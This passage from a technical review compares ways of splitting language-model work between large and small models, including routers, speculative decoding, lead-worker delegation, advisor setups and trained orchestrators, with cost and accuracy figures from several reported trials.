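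More elaborate routers have not always done better. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a benchmark by Li and colleagues in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple baselines. *LLMRank* (2025), which proposes its own router, finds that many others learn to send most questions to whichever single model is best at a given cost. Many routers also need retraining whenever a new model comes out.

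*HyDRA* (2026) describes a router that avoids this retraining. Microsoft's GitHub uses it for Copilot chat in VS Code. A small classifier estimates how much ability a question requires in reasoning, writing code, debugging and using tools. The harness then searches a list for the cheapest model that meets all four requirements, so adding a model only requires a new entry. On SWE-bench Verified, the router cost 54.1% less than always using the strongest model and scored within 0.3 percentage points of it. OpenAI found contamination in that benchmark, which makes the quality figure less reliable. On a separate multilingual test, the router saved 37.5% and lost about three points.

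### Speculative decoding

Cascades and routers assign whole questions, but two models can also share the writing of a single answer. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) start from the observation that many tokens in a difficult text are easy to predict. A small model can therefore write a draft, and the large one only has to correct it:

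1. The small model writes γ tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all of them in a single pass and calculates the probability it would have given to every possible token at each position.
3. Going from left to right, the harness accepts or rejects each drafted token by the rule below.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws one replacement token. If it accepts the whole draft, it draws one additional token from the large model's probabilities.

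Let q(x) be the probability that the small model gave to a drafted token x, and p(x) the probability that the large model gives it. The harness accepts the token with probability

min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))

Speculative sampling always keeps a token proposed by the small model if the large model gives it at least as high a probability, and sometimes rejects it if the large model gives it a lower one. After a rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the large and small models give to token x. The replacement is therefore always a token that the large model rates as more likely than the small model does.

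Suppose the small model continues "The sky is" with "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" 30% of the time, while the large model would pick "blue" 50%, "grey" 30% and "dark" 20% of the time. The harness keeps five out of seven drafts of "blue", or 50% of all cases, and every draft of "grey", or 30%. In the remaining 20%, it rejects "blue" and replaces it with "dark", the only word the large model would pick more often than the small model does. Each word therefore appears as often as if the large model had written it.

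The same argument works for any two models. A token x reaches the output as an accepted draft with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)), and as a replacement with probability p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). These probabilities add up to p(x), so a poor draft model slows the system but makes the output neither better nor worse. The check only tests agreement with the large model, so that model's own mistakes remain.

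If the harness accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, the first token of a pass always arrives, the second arrives with probability α, the third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and five drafted tokens, the large model produces an average of 3.69 tokens per pass. If the small model's running time is negligible, text is generated 3.69 times as fast. But the large model processes six positions to produce those 3.69 tokens, so it does 63% more arithmetic than usual.

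Speculative decoding requires extra arithmetic, but it can still be worthwhile when a processor serves few users and would otherwise sit idle while it fetches weights, since one fetch lets it check the whole draft. A busy data centre may have no spare capacity for the extra arithmetic. Speculative decoding therefore mainly saves time, and it lowers a customer's bill only if the provider's costs fall and the provider passes on the saving.

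Leviathan and colleagues tested the method on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, with one request at a time. The best draft model, with 77 million parameters, made translation 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast and summarisation 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast, depending on how the models chose their tokens. On one translation test, an 800-million-parameter draft model had 82% of its tokens accepted, compared with 75% for the smaller one, but it was so much slower that the speedup was 1.7 instead of 3.4. Even a table of which word usually follows which gave a speedup of 1.25, with an acceptance rate of about 20%.

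### Lead and worker

A small model that could never complete a whole task can still do parts of it for a larger lead model. The lead writes a brief, and the small model, or worker, starts with this brief in its context but without the lead's history. The worker then searches, reads files or runs tests in its own agent loop. Only its report goes back into the lead's context, not the files and tool outputs behind it.

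Much of the saving comes from starting the worker with a fresh context. In the first section's example, the agent processed 1,386,000 input tokens over 33 rounds. Suppose a worker can do 20 of those rounds. The lead does the other 13, plus one in which it writes the brief and receives the report. If this extra round adds 2,000 tokens like the others, the lead processes 322,000 input tokens, or 77% fewer. If the worker also starts with 10,000 tokens, it processes 580,000, at its own lower price. Together they process 902,000, about a third fewer than the original agent, because neither context grows as long.

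*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) contrasts this design with cascades and routers, in which one model must solve the entire task by itself. In Delegent, the frontier model reads every report and always produces the final patch or answer. The drawback of any such arrangement is that the worker has only the information in the brief, and the lead may miss what a report leaves out.

Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Minions*, developed a version for long documents. A small model on the user's own computer reads the document, and a frontier model in the cloud directs the work without reading it. They first let the two models chat freely, which was very cheap but less accurate. Small experiments with Llama 3.2 3B showed that the model had trouble with complex instructions and long texts. It did 56 points better when it received the parts of a complex instruction as separate requests. On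 a simple extraction task, its performance fell by 13% when the text grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 65,000.

Minions therefore gives the small model one simple instruction and one piece of the document at a time:

1. The cloud model writes a short program that splits the document into chunks and pairs each chunk with instructions, such as finding the total revenue for 2015. Fewer than fifteen lines of code can create hundreds of these jobs.
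2. The program runs on the user's computer, and the local model does the jobs in parallel. For each job it returns an answer with an explanation and a citation, or abstains if the chunk doesn't contain the information.
3. The harness discards the abstentions and sends the remaining results to the cloud model.
4. The cloud model either answers the question or starts another round with new jobs.

The table gives average results for questions about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, with GPT-4o as the cloud model.

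| System | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4% | none |
| Chat between GPT-4o and Llama 8B | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Minions with Llama 8B | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| Minions with Llama 3B | 66.2% | $0.052 |
| Minions with Qwen 3B | 67.6% | $0.039 |

With Llama 8B, Minions reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy for 18% of its cost. The chat reached 87%, recovering only two thirds of the accuracy gap between the two models, while Minions recovered 95%. The smaller Llama model was less accurate and led to a higher cloud bill. Narayan and colleagues found that larger local models write more compact summaries, so the cloud model has less to read. Models with 1 billion parameters were too weak, reaching only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy.

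These costs leave out the local model's hardware and electricity, which could matter because the local model reads more text when it has more instructions. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, $0.233 corresponds to documents of roughly 90,000 tokens. If the local model applied 16 instructions to every chunk, it would read such a document 16 times. At an assumed price of 5 cents per million tokens, this would cost about 7 cents, more than the cloud bill. The local and cloud costs together would still be about half the cost of GPT-4o alone.

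Doing more work locally also raised the cost of using the cloud model. Going from one instruction per round to 16 added up to 14 points of accuracy but doubled the number of tokens the cloud model had to read. With more than 16, accuracy fell. Cutting the document into chunks of 5 pages instead of 100 added 11.7 points, but the cloud model had to read 2.4 times as many tokens.

Search can be a good alternative to a small worker model when the answer is in a few specific passages. On the financial reports, a program that retrieved 50 or more passages by keyword and gave them to GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o with the full document, and one that searched by meaning offered about the same balance of cost and quality as Minions. A small worker was more useful for summarising novels, where the relevant information is spread throughout the text. Minions came close to the quality of GPT-4o alone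 while the cloud model processed 11,500 tokens instead of 108,185, and the search methods did worse.

### The larger model as advisor

The cheaper model can instead do the whole job and consult the larger one when it gets stuck. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Anthropic recommends this for Claude Sonnet 5, with Claude Fable 5 as the advisor. Sonnet asks for guidance about once per task, and Anthropic reports savings both from this pattern and from having a lead model delegate to workers.

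The cheap model rereads the growing history at its own low price, so the expensive model adds to the bill only when consulted. However, the expensive model can't use the cheap model's cache when it reads about the problem. After 20 rounds, the agent in the earlier example has a context of 50,000 tokens. Reading it once at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens costs 50 cents, while the cheap agent's whole run cost 33 cents. Frequent consultations therefore make sense only if the cheap model can describe its problem briefly. The cheap model must also recognise when it needs help, and it won't consult the expensive model if it is confident in a wrong answer.

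*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) applies a similar idea to single questions. It argues that routing can be wasteful because the large model, when chosen, writes the complete answer even if the small model needed only part of it. In the paper's method, the large model supplies a hint and the small model finishes the answer.

### A small model in charge

An advisor only gives guidance, but a small model can also hand entire subproblems to larger ones. This requires good judgement about which model to call, which prompting alone does not seem to produce. *ToolOrchestra*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a test in which models could delegate exam questions and were told to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B sent 73% of its calls to GPT-5, the most expensive choice. GPT-5 sent 98% of its calls to itself or the smaller GPT-5-mini.

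The paper's method trains Qwen3-8B for the role by reinforcement learning. The resulting Orchestrator-8B works in an ordinary agent loop of up to 50 rounds. Its tools include web search, a program that runs code, specialised models for mathematics and programming, and general models up to GPT-5. For each attempt at a training task, the reward depends on these quantities:

- whether the final result is correct
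- the cost of all tokens in dollars, counted as a penalty
- the time taken, also counted as a penalty
- how often the model used each tool.

The training program rescales each quantity to lie between 0 and 1 across a group of attempts at the same task. It then multiplies each one by a weight for how much the user cares about it, and adds up the results:

reward = sum of (weight × rescaled quantity) if the result is correct, otherwise 0

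A failed attempt gets no reward, however little it cost, so the model can't score well just by spending less. Among correct attempts, cheaper and faster ones get more reward if the user has given weight to cost and time. Training also varied the available tools and their prices, so that the model would learn to choose tools from their descriptions instead of memorising which one is best.

The next table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions; FRAMES, whose questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles; and tau2-bench. Costs and times are averages for HLE and FRAMES.

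| System | HLE | FRAMES | tau2-bench | Cost per question | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search and code | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 that can also call other models | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B that can call other models | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator-8B | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 |

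The comparison with the untrained Qwen3-8B is the most informative, because it has the same size and tools as Orchestrator-8B. Training raised the score by about seven or eight points on each test and cut the cost by two thirds. Orchestrator-8B's lead over GPT-5 is less certain. GPT-5's published score on tau2-bench is 84.2%, higher than Orchestrator-8B's, but the experimenters could not reproduce it. GPT-5 also received no training as an orchestrator, and its scores fell sharply when it could call other models, because it relied heavily on GPT-5-mini.

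The cost figures price the input and output tokens of both open and commercial models at API rates. They therefore include more than the cloud costs in Minions, which left out the local model. They don't include the cost of training the orchestrator, which took 16 Nvidia H100 processors, about 4,000 synthetic tasks and an existing dataset. A company would have to spread that cost over many questions.

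Orchestrator-8B's performance also depends on which models it can call. When the experimenters replaced them with models it had not used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1, its HLE score fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. It still did better and cost less than every untrained orchestrator with the same models, so some of its skill in choosing models carried over. Its final answers are checked externally for correctness only during training, so a user who needs reliable results has to add a check at run time.

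### Learned delegation between several agents

ToolOrchestra trains one model to manage the rest. *Router-R1* (2025) had already turned the router itself into a language model that alternates between reasoning and calling other models, with a training reward that includes cost. Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *History Matters*, spread the decision over all the agents. Each agent keeps its existing skills and learns only whether to do the current task, delegate it or stay idle. Its reward for a step is

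α × (result of the work) − β × (its own cost)

where α and β set the relative importance of the two (this α has nothing to do with the acceptance rate above). All agents share the reward for the result, but each pays for what it does itself, and delegating costs less than doing the work. In the simplest arrangement, a strong agent can delegate to a cheaper one, which can delegate to a third that is cheaper still.

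Lu and colleagues also consider agents that need an incentive to accept work, as agents owned by different companies might. In one example, agent A loses a little by helping agent B, and B can later do A a large favour without losing anything. If B can take A's past actions into account, it can do the favour only when A has helped. A then has a reason to help, and B's expected return is 6. If B can consider only the current situation, A gains nothing by helping, and B's return never exceeds 5. The agents can avoid storing the whole history by paying each other in virtual money, because an agent's balance summarises how much it has contributed.

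A company that runs all its own models has little need for such incentives, because it can assign the work directly. The basic model also assumes that every agent has full information about the others' abilities and costs on the task. Routers and orchestrators need training because they lack this information, so the basic model leaves out the hardest part of delegation.

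## How much does delegation save in measured trials?

The most detailed published test of the lead-and-worker design is Delegent, which Gu and Lin built around Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents. Claude Code lets a main agent start subagents, but these normally run on an expensive model too. Gu and Lin added a relay that sends the main agent's requests to a frontier model and the subagents' requests to a small model on the user's hardware.

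The lead model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol (Sol) at a high reasoning setting. The two workers were Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and fits on a single workstation processor, and MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2 billion and fits on a laptop. Neither worker could replace the lead, since Qwen on its own solved five of 30 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming jobs, and MiniCPM solved none.

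In a short instruction, Gu and Lin tell the lead that it rereads the whole conversation in every round, so the cheapest plan is the one in which it takes the fewest rounds. They tell it to delegate investigation, such as finding the code behind a bug, and verification, such as running the tests, but to make the code changes itself. They also tell it to start independent workers together, ask each for a report of at most 150 words, keep no task list, and check any reported fact that a fix depends on.

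### Coding and search results

In the baseline, Sol worked in the same harness without the instruction, and its subagents also ran on Sol. A task counted as solved if the final code passed hidden tests. Percentages in the table are relative to the baseline.

| Task set | System | Solved | Frontier cost per task | Cost with the worker at market prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | Sol alone | 46 | $0.244 | $0.244 |
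| | With Qwen 27B | 46 | $0.108 (44%) | $0.139 (57%) |
| | With MiniCPM 2B | 47 | $0.129 (53%) | not sold |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 tasks) | Sol alone | 63 | $0.617 | $0.617 |
| | With Qwen 27B | 63 | $0.227 (37%) | $0.266 (43%) |
| | With MiniCPM 2B | 62 | $0.274 (44%) | not sold |
| DeepSWE (50 tasks) | Sol alone | 29 | $2.110 | $2.110 |
| | With Qwen 27B | 29 | $0.704 (33%) | $0.806 (38%) |
| | With MiniCPM 2B | 30 | $0.712 (34%) | not sold |

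Delegation cut the frontier cost by 47% to 67%, and the number of solved tasks never differed from the baseline by more than one. Longer tasks brought larger savings. When Sol alone needed fewer than 25 calls to the model, delegation typically cut the frontier cost by about 40%, though 11% of these tasks became more expensive. When Sol alone needed more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost by about three quarters.

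Qwen's cost in the last column is based on the rates of Chutes, a hosting company: 3.9 cents per million input tokens, a tenth of that for repeated input, and $1.25 per million output tokens. On DeepSWE, the worker's tokens could cost almost 14 times as much before the saving disappeared. But a provider can charge these rates because it shares each processor among many customers. A user who rented one at an assumed $2 an hour and ran one task at a time would pay $1.27 for the 38 minutes that a typical DeepSWE task takes, which is nearly all of the $1.41 saved on the lead.

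Delegation also made the work slower. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short tasks from SWE-bench Verified took about twice as long.

For search, the lead and a Qwen worker got 663 of 694 questions right, as many as Sol alone, and the frontier cost fell from 9.1 cents per question to 3.7 cents, or 41% of the original. The saving depended on how much text the lead would otherwise have read. On one collection of files, where Sol could run a command that returns only matching lines, the cost fell to 63% of the original. It fell to between 25% and 31% on ClimbMix, a large collection of web text, because the search tool there returned whole documents. Gu and Lin consider ClimbMix more typical of searching the web.

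The 59% saving on search excludes the worker's cost, which is unknown because the logs don't record its tokens for each call. Each question took an average of 194 calls to the worker, so delegation lowers the total cost only if a call costs less than 0.028 cents. In the coding trials, a call to the same worker, Qwen, cost between 0.09 and 0.12 cents. Search calls are probably cheaper, since Qwen answered them without reasoning first, but they would have to cost less than a third as much. Someone who runs the worker on their own processor, which would otherwise sit idle, gets the 59% saving, but someone who pays for its tokens might save nothing.

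### Where the savings come from

In the baseline, Sol already delegated to copies of itself. It started these subagents on 98% of the DeepSWE tasks, and they accounted for 53% of its cost. Moving the subagents' work to the small model, Qwen, explains about 80% of the saving. The rest comes from the main agent, which took 46 rounds per task with Qwen, down from 84 in the baseline. It ran tests once or twice per task instead of about eight times, and it made almost none of the 23 calls per task it had previously made for its task list and messages to subagents.

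Gu and Lin also varied the instruction and the subagents' model separately on the 50 DeepSWE tasks.

| Subagents run on | Instruction | Solved | Frontier cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen 27B | No | 28 | 55% |
| Qwen 27B | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM 2B | No | 22 | 51% |
| MiniCPM 2B | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The instruction alone cuts the cost by 40 percentage points, and replacing the Sol subagents with Qwen then cuts it by another 27. Gu and Lin therefore credit the instruction with about three fifths of the saving. That share depends on the order of the changes. Replacing the subagents first saves 45 points, and adding the instruction then saves 22, or only a third of the total. The savings overlap because the instruction reduces the amount of work that subagents do, and a cheaper model reduces the cost of that work. A buyer with no small model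 could still save 40% by changing the instructions.

Without the instruction, the team with MiniCPM solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than Sol alone. Gu and Lin argue that the instruction keeps the main coding work with the lead, so a weak worker mostly needs more calls and does little damage. With the instruction, MiniCPM made 106 calls per task and Qwen made 82. Qwen's subagents searched the code about 24 times per task, read about 30 files or parts of files and ran the tests 12 times. Nearly all the files they wrote were throwaway scripts. MiniCPM still edited the source code in 9 of the 50 tasks.

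The saving was smaller with a different lead. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts, and it took 18 rounds per DeepSWE task alone and 13 with a worker. Delegating cut its cost to 69% of what it was alone, compared with 34% for Sol (averages over the two workers). Opus delegated mostly before its first edit, to learn about the code, and its briefs were about 130 words, compared with 45 for Sol's. It solved 34 tasks alone and an average of 38 with a worker. A lead that does little routine work leaves less for a cheaper model to take over, so Delegent's main result may not apply to other frontier models.

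### Did delegation cost any solved tasks?

Gu and Lin claim that delegation causes no loss in performance, and the equal scores look like strong support. But 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss. If Sol solves 29 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 71%. Comparing two systems on the same tasks is more precise, because both face the same easy and hard ones. The approximate 95% margin for the difference in their success rates is then

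margin = 1.96 × √(tasks that only one system solved) ÷ (number of tasks)

The totals don't show how many DeepSWE tasks only one of the two systems solved. If there were ten such tasks, five solved by each system, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be 12 percentage points in either direction. An exact tie is also partly luck, because two equally good systems would split ten such tasks evenly only about a quarter of the time.

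The drop from 29 to 22 could also be chance, unless the team with MiniCPM solved almost no tasks that Sol alone failed. So the evidence that the instruction prevents losses is suggestive at best, as is the rise to 34 with the instruction and Sol subagents.

Combining the task sets gives better evidence. Sol alone and Sol with Qwen each solved 138 of the 175 coding tasks. If a fifth of the tasks were solved by one system but not the other, the margin of error on the difference in solve rates is about 7 percentage points. For the 694 search questions, the margin is at most about 2 points. But Sol alone answered only 4.5% of those questions wrong, so a loss of 2 points would increase errors by almost half.

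Gu and Lin's choice of coding tasks could also hide a loss. They sampled only from tasks that every system had finished without a technical failure. If slow local workers cause more such failures, the sample leaves out some of the cases in which delegation does worst. Reruns may also have helped the baseline, Sol alone. When an agent failed after the harness had shortened its conversation history, Gu and Lin ran the task again with the full history. They did this for every system, but Sol alone probably had the longest histories and so the most reruns.

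Delegating the coding tasks would save money even if it lowered the success rate somewhat. The cost per verified success on DeepSWE, including the worker's cost, fell from $3.64 to $1.39. If the true success rate with Qwen were 46% instead of 58%, the cost would be $1.75, and it would reach the baseline only at a success rate of about 22%. A buyer who can recognise failures and try again therefore has good reason to delegate such tasks. But the trial can't rule out a drop of several percentage points in the success rate, which would matter to a buyer who needs as many tasks solved as possible.

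### Cursor rebuilds SQLite

Delegent's tasks take minutes, but Cursor tested delegation on a job that took many agents hours. Wilson Lin describes how a swarm of agents received the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database program, and had to build the program from scratch in the language Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, SQLite's source code or its tests. Planner agents divided the job, and worker agents wrote the code.

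Cursor measured progress with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents about the suite. Staff also read the code after each run to look for shortcuts. After four hours, the four main configurations passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, and all of them later reached 100%. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the costs of these four runs and of two more, in which Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each worked alone.

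| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. In the cheapest run, the workers cost only $411, while Opus cost about $928 despite using a small fraction of the tokens. In the GPT-5.5 run, the planners cost $1,192 and the workers $9,373. Worker costs account for nearly all of the difference between the two runs' totals.

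This gap appears to come partly from token use, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to Composer's low price. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the cheapest run 2.6 billion, so GPT-5.5's workers must have used at least 3.9 times as many tokens as Composer's. They cost 23 times as much, so the difference in price per token explains a factor of six at most. A single run of each cannot show whether GPT-5.5 regularly needs that many tokens or this run went badly.

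The choice of planner also affected how many tokens the workers used. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that its planning cost slightly less. However, the workers under Fable used several times as many tokens as those under Opus and must have cost at least $1,300, which made the Fable team more expensive overall.

The fairest comparisons in the table keep the planner the same. Replacing the workers with Composer cut the cost by 74% with Opus as the planner and by 89% with Fable. But Cursor graded the two additional runs only informally and draws no conclusions about their quality. Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work for less than the team of Fable and Composer, so using a moderately priced model for everything can save more than pairing an expensive planner with a cheap worker.

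Cursor did not report a run with Composer in both roles, so the trial doesn't show that the job needed a frontier planner. Cursor also had an interest in the result, because it makes Composer and sets its price, and its new owner, SpaceX, controls Grok. Cursor left out GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer frontier model, because it worked poorly with the existing prompts and Cursor had no time to adjust them. The prompts may therefore suit some of the tested models better than others. The models may also have learned parts of SQLite's public source code in training, which would make the job easier than writing a new program of the same size.

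The harness mattered as well. With Cursor's previous version, the configurations passed between 11% and 77% of the suite after four hours. Cursor had to stop the earlier Grok run after its agents produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the new run. A company that copied only the choice of models might not get similar results.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic has tested both a lead model with workers and a small model with an advisor. In the first arrangement, Claude Fable 5 delegated to Claude Sonnet 5 on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. According to The Decoder, the team reached 96% of Fable's performance at 46% of its cost. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post by a company that sells add-ons for Claude Code, gives the underlying figures as 86.8% accuracy at $18.53 per question for the team and 90.8% at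 $40.56 for Fable alone. Each correct answer cost $21 with the team and $45 without it. Fable alone answered four more questions correctly in every hundred, and each additional correct answer cost about $550.

Claude Fast also reports a less favourable result from a test by Lance Martin, an engineer at Anthropic. On an easier set of BrowseComp questions, which required about an eightieth as much reading, adding Sonnet workers raised the cost by 60% without improving the results.

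Anthropic's documentation includes a small trial with a more carefully chosen baseline. In *Coordinator pattern*, Abrams (2026) had a team of models find the entrance fee and reservation rules of the ten largest national parks in the contiguous United States, all checked against official pages. Fable planned the research and Sonnet workers read the pages. The baseline was a single Fable agent told to confirm every fact from at least two sources, so that both would do about the same amount of reading. The team was roughly 2.5 times cheaper and three times faster, and Sonnet processed 84% to 98% of the team's input tokens.

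The result depends on that instruction to the single agent. Without it, Fable read one source per fact and cost less than the team. Abrams argues, fairly, that this product is less thorough, but a buyer satisfied with one source would lose money by delegating. More checking also doesn't catch every error. In the published run, both versions listed the parks from memory, wrongly included Kings Canyon instead of Great Smoky Mountains, and then verified Kings Canyon's fees.

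For the advisor arrangement, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 with occasional advice from Fable 5 reached about 92% of Fable's performance on SWE-bench Pro at 63% of the cost. The podcast SuperDataScience adds the results for Sonnet alone, from a test on 482 tasks:

| System | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 alone | about 75% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as advisor | 84% | $1.40 | $1.67 |
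| Fable 5 alone | 92% | about $2.22 | about $2.42 |

The advisor saves money compared with Fable, but it costs nearly twice as much per task as Sonnet, and each additional solved task costs about $7. The headline saving therefore applies only to buyers who would otherwise use Fable for everything.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports an earlier test in which Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet was set to reason before answering only when it worked alone, which may explain some of the saving. In the same tests, the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus. The pair cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less than Sonnet alone, though Sonnet scored higher than the pair.

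Instructions affect these results too. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* reports that telling Haiku to consult its advisor before changing any file raised its success rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points. Nearly the same instruction lowered accuracy by about 4 points on 1,266 web research questions.

The percentages from these trials would need recalculating for current prices, because the price difference between Fable and Sonnet has since narrowed. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, five times Sonnet 5's introductory price of $2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 for the newer Fable, about 2.7 times the $3 that was to be Sonnet 5's regular price from September 2026. Cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens on Fable 5.2 and would cost 30 cents on Sonnet 5 at the usual tenth of the input price, so moving the repeated reading of a long history to Sonnet would no longer save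 anything by itself.

A buyer can also save money without a second model. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), Fable 5.1 at a low reasoning setting matched Fable 5 at a high one on Cursor's benchmark for a third of the cost. Lower cache prices explain part of this, but at the old prices Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less. On SWE-bench Verified, a medium reasoning setting and shorter written output made Opus 5.5 about 24% cheaper. Gu and Lin kept Sol at the same high setting with and without workers, so their trial doesn't show how much of the saving a lower setting would have achieved without delegation.

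### What the trials count as cost

The percentages from these trials measure different things. The table gives the share of the baseline's cost that remained after delegation.

| Trial | Baseline | Cost counted | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegent, coding with Qwen | Sol with Sol subagents | Lead only | 33% to 44% |
| Delegent, coding with Qwen | Sol with Sol subagents | Lead and worker | 38% to 57% |
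| Delegent, search | Sol alone | Lead only | 41% |
| Cursor, Opus with Composer | Opus alone | Planners and workers | 26% |
| Abrams, national parks | Fable told to check thoroughly | Lead and workers | about 40% |
| Anthropic, Fable with Sonnet workers | Fable alone | Reported cost per question | 46% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet with Fable as advisor | Fable alone | Reported cost per task | 63% |

Gu and Lin use frontier cost as their main measure because they treat the lead's tokens as the scarce resource and assume that the user already owns a processor for the worker. This measure suits someone with a subscription limit and a powerful computer. For a company that pays for every token, the second row is the relevant one, and the search result has no equivalent figure. In the advisor arrangement, a developer could instead leave out the large model's tokens, which are the expensive part of the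 bill, because the usage totals at the top of Anthropic's responses include only the small model's tokens.

None of these figures includes the work of setting up the system. Cursor wrote its own version control software to handle up to about 1,000 code changes per second, and Gu and Lin set some tasks aside to draft their instruction. A company can spread the cost of this work over many tasks, but for a single job it could easily exceed the saving.

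The figures also leave out waiting time. Abrams's team was faster than a single agent because its workers read different pages at the same time on Anthropic's servers. Delegent was slower because its speed depended on the local processors that ran the small model. Better hardware would shorten the wait, but the user would have to pay for it.

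## Which subtasks can go to a smaller model, and when does delegation cost more than it saves?

Whether delegating a subtask saves money depends largely on what the lead model spends before and after the worker does its part. Jain (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, sets out the full bill. Delegation pays only if

context + brief + worker + review + recovery < cost of doing the work directly

Context is the cost of having the lead model read the task and reread its own history while it delegates. Review is the cost of judging the worker's output, and recovery is the cost of repairing or redoing it. The lead model's price usually applies to everything except the worker's own work, so a cheaper worker reduces only one of the five costs.

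### How a free worker can lose money

Suppose the lead has a 50,000-token history and needs a 1,000-token function. Cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens and output costs $20 per million, the rates Jain used for Claude Opus 5.5. The worker costs nothing because it runs on an otherwise idle processor. In one case out of five, the lead rejects the worker's function and writes its own.

| Item | Lead writes the function | Worker writes the function |
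|---|---|---|
| Rereading the history | 1.0 cent (one round) | 2.0 cents (two rounds) |
| Writing the function | 2.0 cents | none |
| Writing a 500-token brief | none | 1.0 cent |
| Writing a 200-token verdict | none | 0.4 cents |
| Redoing one function in five | none | 0.6 cents |
| Total | 3.0 cents | 4.0 cents |

The table omits the cost of reading the finished function back, which is the same either way. Delegation costs a third more even though the worker is free. If the brief and verdict stayed the same, delegation would break even at a function of about 1,600 tokens.

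The result is very different if finding a fact takes ten file reads. If each read adds 2,000 tokens and the lead does the search itself, it costs about 12 cents to reread the lead's history and 8 cents to read the new text, at Jain's rate of $4 per million tokens for uncached input. If a worker does the search and returns a 300-token report, the lead's share of the cost is about 3 cents. That leaves 17 cents to cover the worker and any mistakes, and the files never enter the lead's history. The best subtasks to delegate are therefore those that would take the lead many rounds but have a short result.

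If the lead has to redo a share r of the worker's results, the condition becomes

context + brief + worker + review < (1 − r) × cost of doing the work directly

This is the break-even condition for a cascade, plus the lead's extra spending. If that spending alone exceeds the direct cost, delegation loses money even if the worker never makes a mistake.

### Jain's trials on small coding tasks

Jain, an independent researcher, found losses of this kind in three small studies. In all three, Claude Opus 5.5 was the lead and the workers were compressed versions of open models with about 30 billion parameters, roughly 3 billion of them active. The first study used five programming tasks, with three attempts at each per condition. The second used 15 small invented code repositories, again with three attempts at each. The third, a follow-up, used the same repositories with a different worker. Jain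 used hidden tests to judge whether each session succeeded. The costs in the table are the lead's at list prices and exclude the cost of running the worker.

| Study | Who wrote the code | Sessions that passed | Lead's cost per session | Lead's cost per verified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Opus | 15 of 15 | $0.136 | $0.136 |
| First | Qwen3-Coder, as one package | 12 of 15 | $0.171 | $0.214 |
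| First | Qwen3-Coder, in several packages if the lead wished | 14 of 15 | $0.186 | $0.199 |
| Second | Opus | 45 of 45 | $0.153 | $0.153 |
| Second | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 12 of 45 | $0.350 | $1.313 |
| Follow-up | Qwen3-Coder | 0 of 45 | $0.356 | no successes |

With Nemotron, each verified success cost 8.6 times as much as when Opus wrote the code itself. Failures account for most of that factor, but even if every session with Nemotron had passed, delegation would have cost 2.3 times as much as direct work. In the first study, where the worker usually succeeded, a delegated session still cost 26% to 37% more than direct work. Jain's records don't show how much of the extra spending went into briefs and how much into review.

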